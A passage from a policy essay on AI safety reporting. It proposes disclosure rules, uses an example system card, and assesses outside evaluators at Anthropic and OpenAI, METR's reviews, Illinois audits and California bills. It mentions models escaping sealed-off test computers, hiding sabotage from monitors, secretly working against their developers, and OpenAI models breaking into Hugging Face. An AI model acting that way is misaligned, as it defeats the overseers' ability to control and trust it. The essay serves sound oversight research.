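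As drafted, the rule on full results would let the hypothetical developer register only the ten-minute escape test and leave out the hour-long run, in which the model escaped in 15 percent of attempts. The rule therefore also needs to require developers to report any unregistered test in which the model crossed a registered threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent, the developer would have to report the hour-long result.

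The equal-prominence rule is based on the rules for adjusted profits and drug advertising. It has to cover announcements as well as reports, because OpenAI's announcement about Astra omitted the decline in monitorability, which was reported in the system card. The rule also needs a definition of "main limit". A workable definition would include at least any failed threshold, any decline from the previous model on the same measure, and any known reason why the test might understate the danger.

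The rule on changed metrics would require the least work. xAI, for example, would have had to score Grok 4.5's answers under both the old and the revised rules of its honesty test. A developer that can no longer run the old test, perhaps because the software it needs no longer exists, should be able to say so instead.

### One system card, before and after

Suppose that the same hypothetical developer calls its models Heron 1 and Heron 2. It opens Heron 2 to the public as a preview, and three weeks later it publishes this card:

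> Heron 2 Preview is our safest model yet. It escaped from a sealed-off computer in 3 percent of attempts, down from 12 percent for Heron 1 and below our threshold of 5 percent. On our improved refusal test, it declined 96 percent of harmful requests. Heron 1's published score was 90 percent.

The developer's own records contain more:

| Test | Threshold | Heron 1 | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes within ten minutes | At most 5% | 12% | 3% |
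| Escapes within an hour | None | Not tested | 15% |
| Sabotage hidden from a monitor | At most 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful requests declined, old marking | At least 85% | 90% | 88% |
| Harmful requests declined, new marking | None | 97% | 96% |

Every number in the card is correct, but the apparent improvement comes from comparing Heron 2's score under the new marking rules with Heron 1's score under the old ones. Heron 2 declined slightly fewer harmful requests than Heron 1 under either set of rules. The card also leaves out the sabotage test, which Heron 2 failed.

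Under the five rules, the developer would have to publish something like this on or before the first day of the preview:

> Heron 2 Preview failed one of its three registered tests. It hid sabotage from a monitor in 18 percent of attempts, above our threshold of 10 percent. Heron 1 did so in 8 percent. Heron 2 escaped from a sealed-off computer in 3 percent of ten-minute attempts, compared with 12 percent for Heron 1 and a threshold of 5 percent. When we allowed an hour, it escaped in 15 percent of attempts. Heron 2 declined 88 percent of harmful requests under our old marking rules, compared with 90 percent for Heron 1, and 96 percent under our new ones, compared with 97 percent for Heron 1. The new rules leave out requests that our markers could not agree were harmful.

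The revised card is about twice as long but still easy to read. The developer can still release Heron 2, but it can no longer call the model its safest without putting the sabotage result beside that claim. SB 53 might already require the developer to include that result if it ran the test under its safety framework. The draft rules would settle the question without an argument over what a "summary" must contain.

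The revised card still has weaknesses. Heron 2 escaped in 6 of 200 ten-minute attempts, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate, about 1.4 to 6.4 percent, includes the 5 percent threshold. None of the five rules clearly requires the developer to mention this, so the list of main limits should include margins of error. The developer also chose the threshold itself, and readers have to trust that it reported the numbers correctly unless someone outside the company checks them.

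### The case for flexible rules

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, has defended laws that make developers disclose their safety practices without prescribing them. The case for such laws is that tests go out of date quickly and legislators know less about the technology than the companies do. If a law named a specific test, companies would also have a reason to train their models to pass it, which could raise the score without making the models safer.

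The draft rules avoid part of this problem because they leave the choice of tests and thresholds to the developer. A developer could drop an outdated test by amending its plan. But it could also game the rules by registering only tests it expected to pass, or by registering so many that a failure would be hard to find. Requiring one main measure for each danger would limit both tactics, though the developer could still choose an easy measure.

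More seriously, the rules could discourage developers from looking for danger. If the hypothetical developer must publish the hour-long result whenever it crosses the threshold, it can best protect its reputation by never running the hour-long test. Holden Karnofsky described a similar pressure under Anthropic's old policy. The EU code reduces the problem by setting standards for elicitation. A state could do the same, but that would mean telling companies how to test, which supporters of flexible laws want to avoid. Another solution would be to use outside testers who choose their own time limits.

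A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help somebody build one. The EU's split between a full report for the regulator and a summary for the public is a reasonable response, and the draft rules could adopt it. The developer might tell the public only that the model failed a registered test for biological weapons, and give the agency the details. Because the plan lists the test, readers would at least know that the developer had withheld something.

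Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails. People don't read the forms, don't understand them if they do, and already get far more disclosures than they could use. Lawmakers keep adding more because a disclosure rule costs the government little and provokes little opposition.

They mainly criticize disclosure meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar and complicated decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment. System cards would probably fail as advice to ordinary ChatGPT users for the same reasons. But a small expert audience already reads the cards closely. The Midas Project, for example, used them to discover that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing. Registration would help these readers most, since they could compare a report with its plan within hours.

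Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument applies more strongly to reports that keep growing, because length can hide a bad result, as it did in the experiments on complex disclosure. The rule on full results would make system cards longer, so it depends on the rule on prominence to keep a failure from appearing only deep in the document.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a disclosure rule must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules meet this standard. Courts can apply a much more lenient standard to disclosures about goods and services under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision.

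In *Zauderer*, an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The statement was true but could mislead, and the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. Under the ruling, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

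California lost a more recent case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A 2022 law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The court did not regard the reports as commercial speech, because they would make companies express views on contested political questions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

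The draft rules are mostly closer to *Zauderer* because they require facts about a product, such as how often a model escaped from a test computer, the date of a plan, a registered threshold and a score under old marking rules. These facts are not politically controversial in the way that hate speech is. A developer could still argue that a safety report is not an advertisement and that "escape" or "sabotage" is a contested description of what a model did. California would have a stronger reply if the developer had chosen the term and the threshold itself.

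The equal-prominence rule is the most vulnerable of the five to a legal challenge, because the state would decide which caveats a company must put beside its claims. A short list of factual limitations, such as failed thresholds and declines from the previous model, would be easier to defend than a general duty to present risks fairly. A state version of the EU's Measure 7.2 would be even harder to defend, because it would require the company to argue that its risks are acceptable, which is an opinion.

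xAI is testing how far these principles protect AI developers. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used for training. xAI argued that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, a preliminary decision that does not settle whether it is constitutional.

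Developers could also use the trade-secret argument against the draft rules, because a company may not want rivals to copy a test it spent heavily on designing. But a summary of the test and its result would reveal much less than the test questions, and the agency could keep the rest confidential. Developers that follow the EU code would find it hard to argue that the work is unduly burdensome, since they already prepare a more detailed account for EU regulators.

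## Outside assessors and control over their findings

A developer's safety report is easier to trust if someone outside the company has checked the numbers and looked for results the company left out. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. But both companies kept some control over what the assessors may publish, and in Illinois each developer will hire its own auditor.

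### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both agreements followed promises that the companies' chief executives made in September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

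On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

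OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors and gave each a different subject:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. It sets its own priorities within that run.
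- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares these agreements with the Illinois audits. The details on payment at OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

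| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Selected models, records and staff | Governed by rules in the act |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models | A set subject for each assessor | The developer's compliance |
| Payment | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | The developer hires the auditor |
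| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Governed by the act's publication rules |
| Timing | METR's latest review came out a week after its access to data ended | OpenAI can request a delay | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | The developer cannot refuse to be audited |
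| Publication | METR publishes its own results | Assessors publish their own reports | Governed by rules in the act |

The most serious restriction on Transluce is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that such a model at OpenAI sometimes hides sabotage from its monitors, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but not the public. OpenAI could therefore keep the result private by not releasing the model, just as it can postpone a safety report under SB 53.

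Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer told Apollo that colleagues routinely ignored alerts from a monitor, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The rule is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken or not know all the facts. But it also gives OpenAI some control over claims that are hard to prove without its help.

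In return, both assessors may disclose some of what OpenAI withholds. Transluce can say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Readers will at least know that something is missing, though the laboratory experiments suggest that many of them will not be suspicious enough.

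Critics say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees with the most to say. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise".

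OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The right to delay a report can be as valuable to a developer as the right to redact it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments in September that included time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense if the assessor has found that a system card overstated a model's honesty, because customers are relying on the card in the meantime and attackers gain little from the correction.

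### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has disagreed with Anthropic in two published reviews. The more recent one concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a developer that uses its models to help build their successors may improve them faster than anyone can assess the risks. Anthropic addressed the question in its August 2026 Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version Anthropic gave METR differed noticeably from the public one.

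| Document | How much AI was speeding up research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report | Probably by slightly less than 2, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's review | One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, so "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two" |

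Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to 2 and that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher. METR could detect this selective use of context only because it had both versions, which outside readers did not.

The disagreement also extended to one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result.

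Most of the METR staff involved concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. Their main analysis, based on scores from many benchmarks, gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic's August figure was wrong, because it is for a later date and measures how fast models were improving, whereas Anthropic had estimated how much AI was speeding up its research.

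Outsiders can't judge METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Competitors probably would learn something, and if they used it to speed up their own work, publication could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But METR noted that the redactions forced readers to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

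The earlier review was more critical. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

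METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. By then it had the results of its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. METR wrote that without this later evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

On 8 May, METR published two versions of the review, one of the report it had originally received and one that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had not yet released the corrected report. METR advised readers to use the original review. That was sensible, because a reader who saw only the corrected report and the updated review might never learn how weak Anthropic's first argument had been. The American drug trial registry keeps old versions of its entries, and an AI regulator could likewise require developers to keep original reports available after correcting them.

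Both reviews came out about three months after the reports they covered. That delay may be reasonable for careful work, but a developer can release another model in that time.

### What a compliance audit can check

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. The bill also sets rules on auditors' access and on how audit results are reported, kept and published, according to BillTrack50's summary.

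Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. An auditor could settle some disputes that outsiders cannot. With access to OpenAI's internal assessments, for example, an auditor could find out whether the company ever assigned GPT-6 Astra a tier for loss of control. An auditor could also check whether a developer ran the tests it reported and copied the scores correctly.

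A developer writes the framework that it is audited against. Suppose two developers each find that a new model hides sabotage in 18 percent of attempts. The first has promised not to release any model with a rate above 10 percent. The second has promised to "consider the results of sabotage testing" before a release. If both release their models, the first fails its audit, while the second passes if meeting minutes show that its managers considered the result.

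A demanding auditor cannot correct this, because the second developer complied. The audit may even worsen the problem by giving developers another reason to avoid precise promises.

A yearly audit could deter violations and uncover bad habits, but it would come too late to help customers decide whether to trust a system card on the day of release.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Without an equivalent of accounting standards, an AI assessor often has to decide what would count as evidence before checking anything.

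Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution, in which developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI:

1. Training did not encourage models to undermine their developer's control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke them into doing so.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
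4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims are much easier to test than a promise to manage risk responsibly. A single confirmed attempt during internal use would disprove the third. The others depend on judgement, since someone has to decide how demanding the tests must be. Cotra's objection therefore still applies, but it is a reason to publish more of the evidence alongside an assessment rather than wait for a perfect method.

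### Who chooses and pays

An assessor that depends on a developer has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report makes it 20 percentage points more likely that the developer will immediately switch to another firm, the report costs the auditor an expected $1 million (0.2 × $5 million).

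Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an assessor. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce also hopes to return in 2027. Losing access could hurt an organization that mainly studies advanced models more than losing a fee would.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

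The last point weakens Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors work for a government regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's permission.

But Gyges's unqualified "no" is too strong. METR said in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. In November METR disagreed with Anthropic again. These reviews show that an assessor with close ties to a company can still find and publish errors that other outsiders would have missed. However, METR agreed both times that the overall risk was low, so the reviews don't prove that it would be equally frank if its conclusions threatened a release worth billions of dollars.

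The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Many of those auditors reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

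Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive. But the auditors in Gujarat had a clear legal limit and a physical quantity to measure, and many still reported what suited their clients. AI assessors have more room for judgement, so a biased one would be harder to catch.

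In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client. The Act also moved responsibility for hiring and paying the auditor from the executives, whose figures are being audited, to a committee of independent directors. The money still comes from the company.

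AI developers could quickly arrange for a board committee to select the assessors and decide disputes over redactions. OpenAI has part of such a system, since Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A state could go further by assigning assessors itself and paying them from a fee on developers. It would need enough qualified organizations to choose from, and one organization, METR, currently works for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

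### California's plans

California has begun to build a supply of outside assessors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organizations can verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. A registry makes it harder for a developer to hire an auditor that is unqualified or has close ties to it, but the developer can still choose among registered auditors.

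SB 813 could help with weak frameworks. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill described the new verifiers as "effectively super-auditors", able to assess whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. A verifier could then distinguish between the two developers in the sabotage example, even if both frameworks satisfied the law.

The Carnegie guide to SB 53, published in November, also recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want the state to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They regard SB 53 as a first step in which the state trusts developers to design their own practices while government bodies gain the means to verify their claims.

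The guide's list of contributors illustrates how hard it may be to find assessors without ties to the companies. One of the writers works at Transluce. Another has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. A third writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' confidential summaries. These ties don't discredit the guide, but strict independence rules would exclude many of the people who know the most.

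On 7 December, California lawmakers proposed the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors inside major AI companies. The bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). State officials could halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

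Audits that covered development could stop a developer from delaying bad news by delaying a release, provided that auditors can report on models the company uses only internally. A legal right to be present during development would also make auditors less dependent on the company's goodwill than METR and Transluce are now. But if the developer could still choose the auditors and redact their reports, it would keep much of its control over what the public learns. The state could reduce that control by selecting the auditors, deciding disputes over redactions and publishing the findings itself, as the FDA has at times done with its rejection letters.
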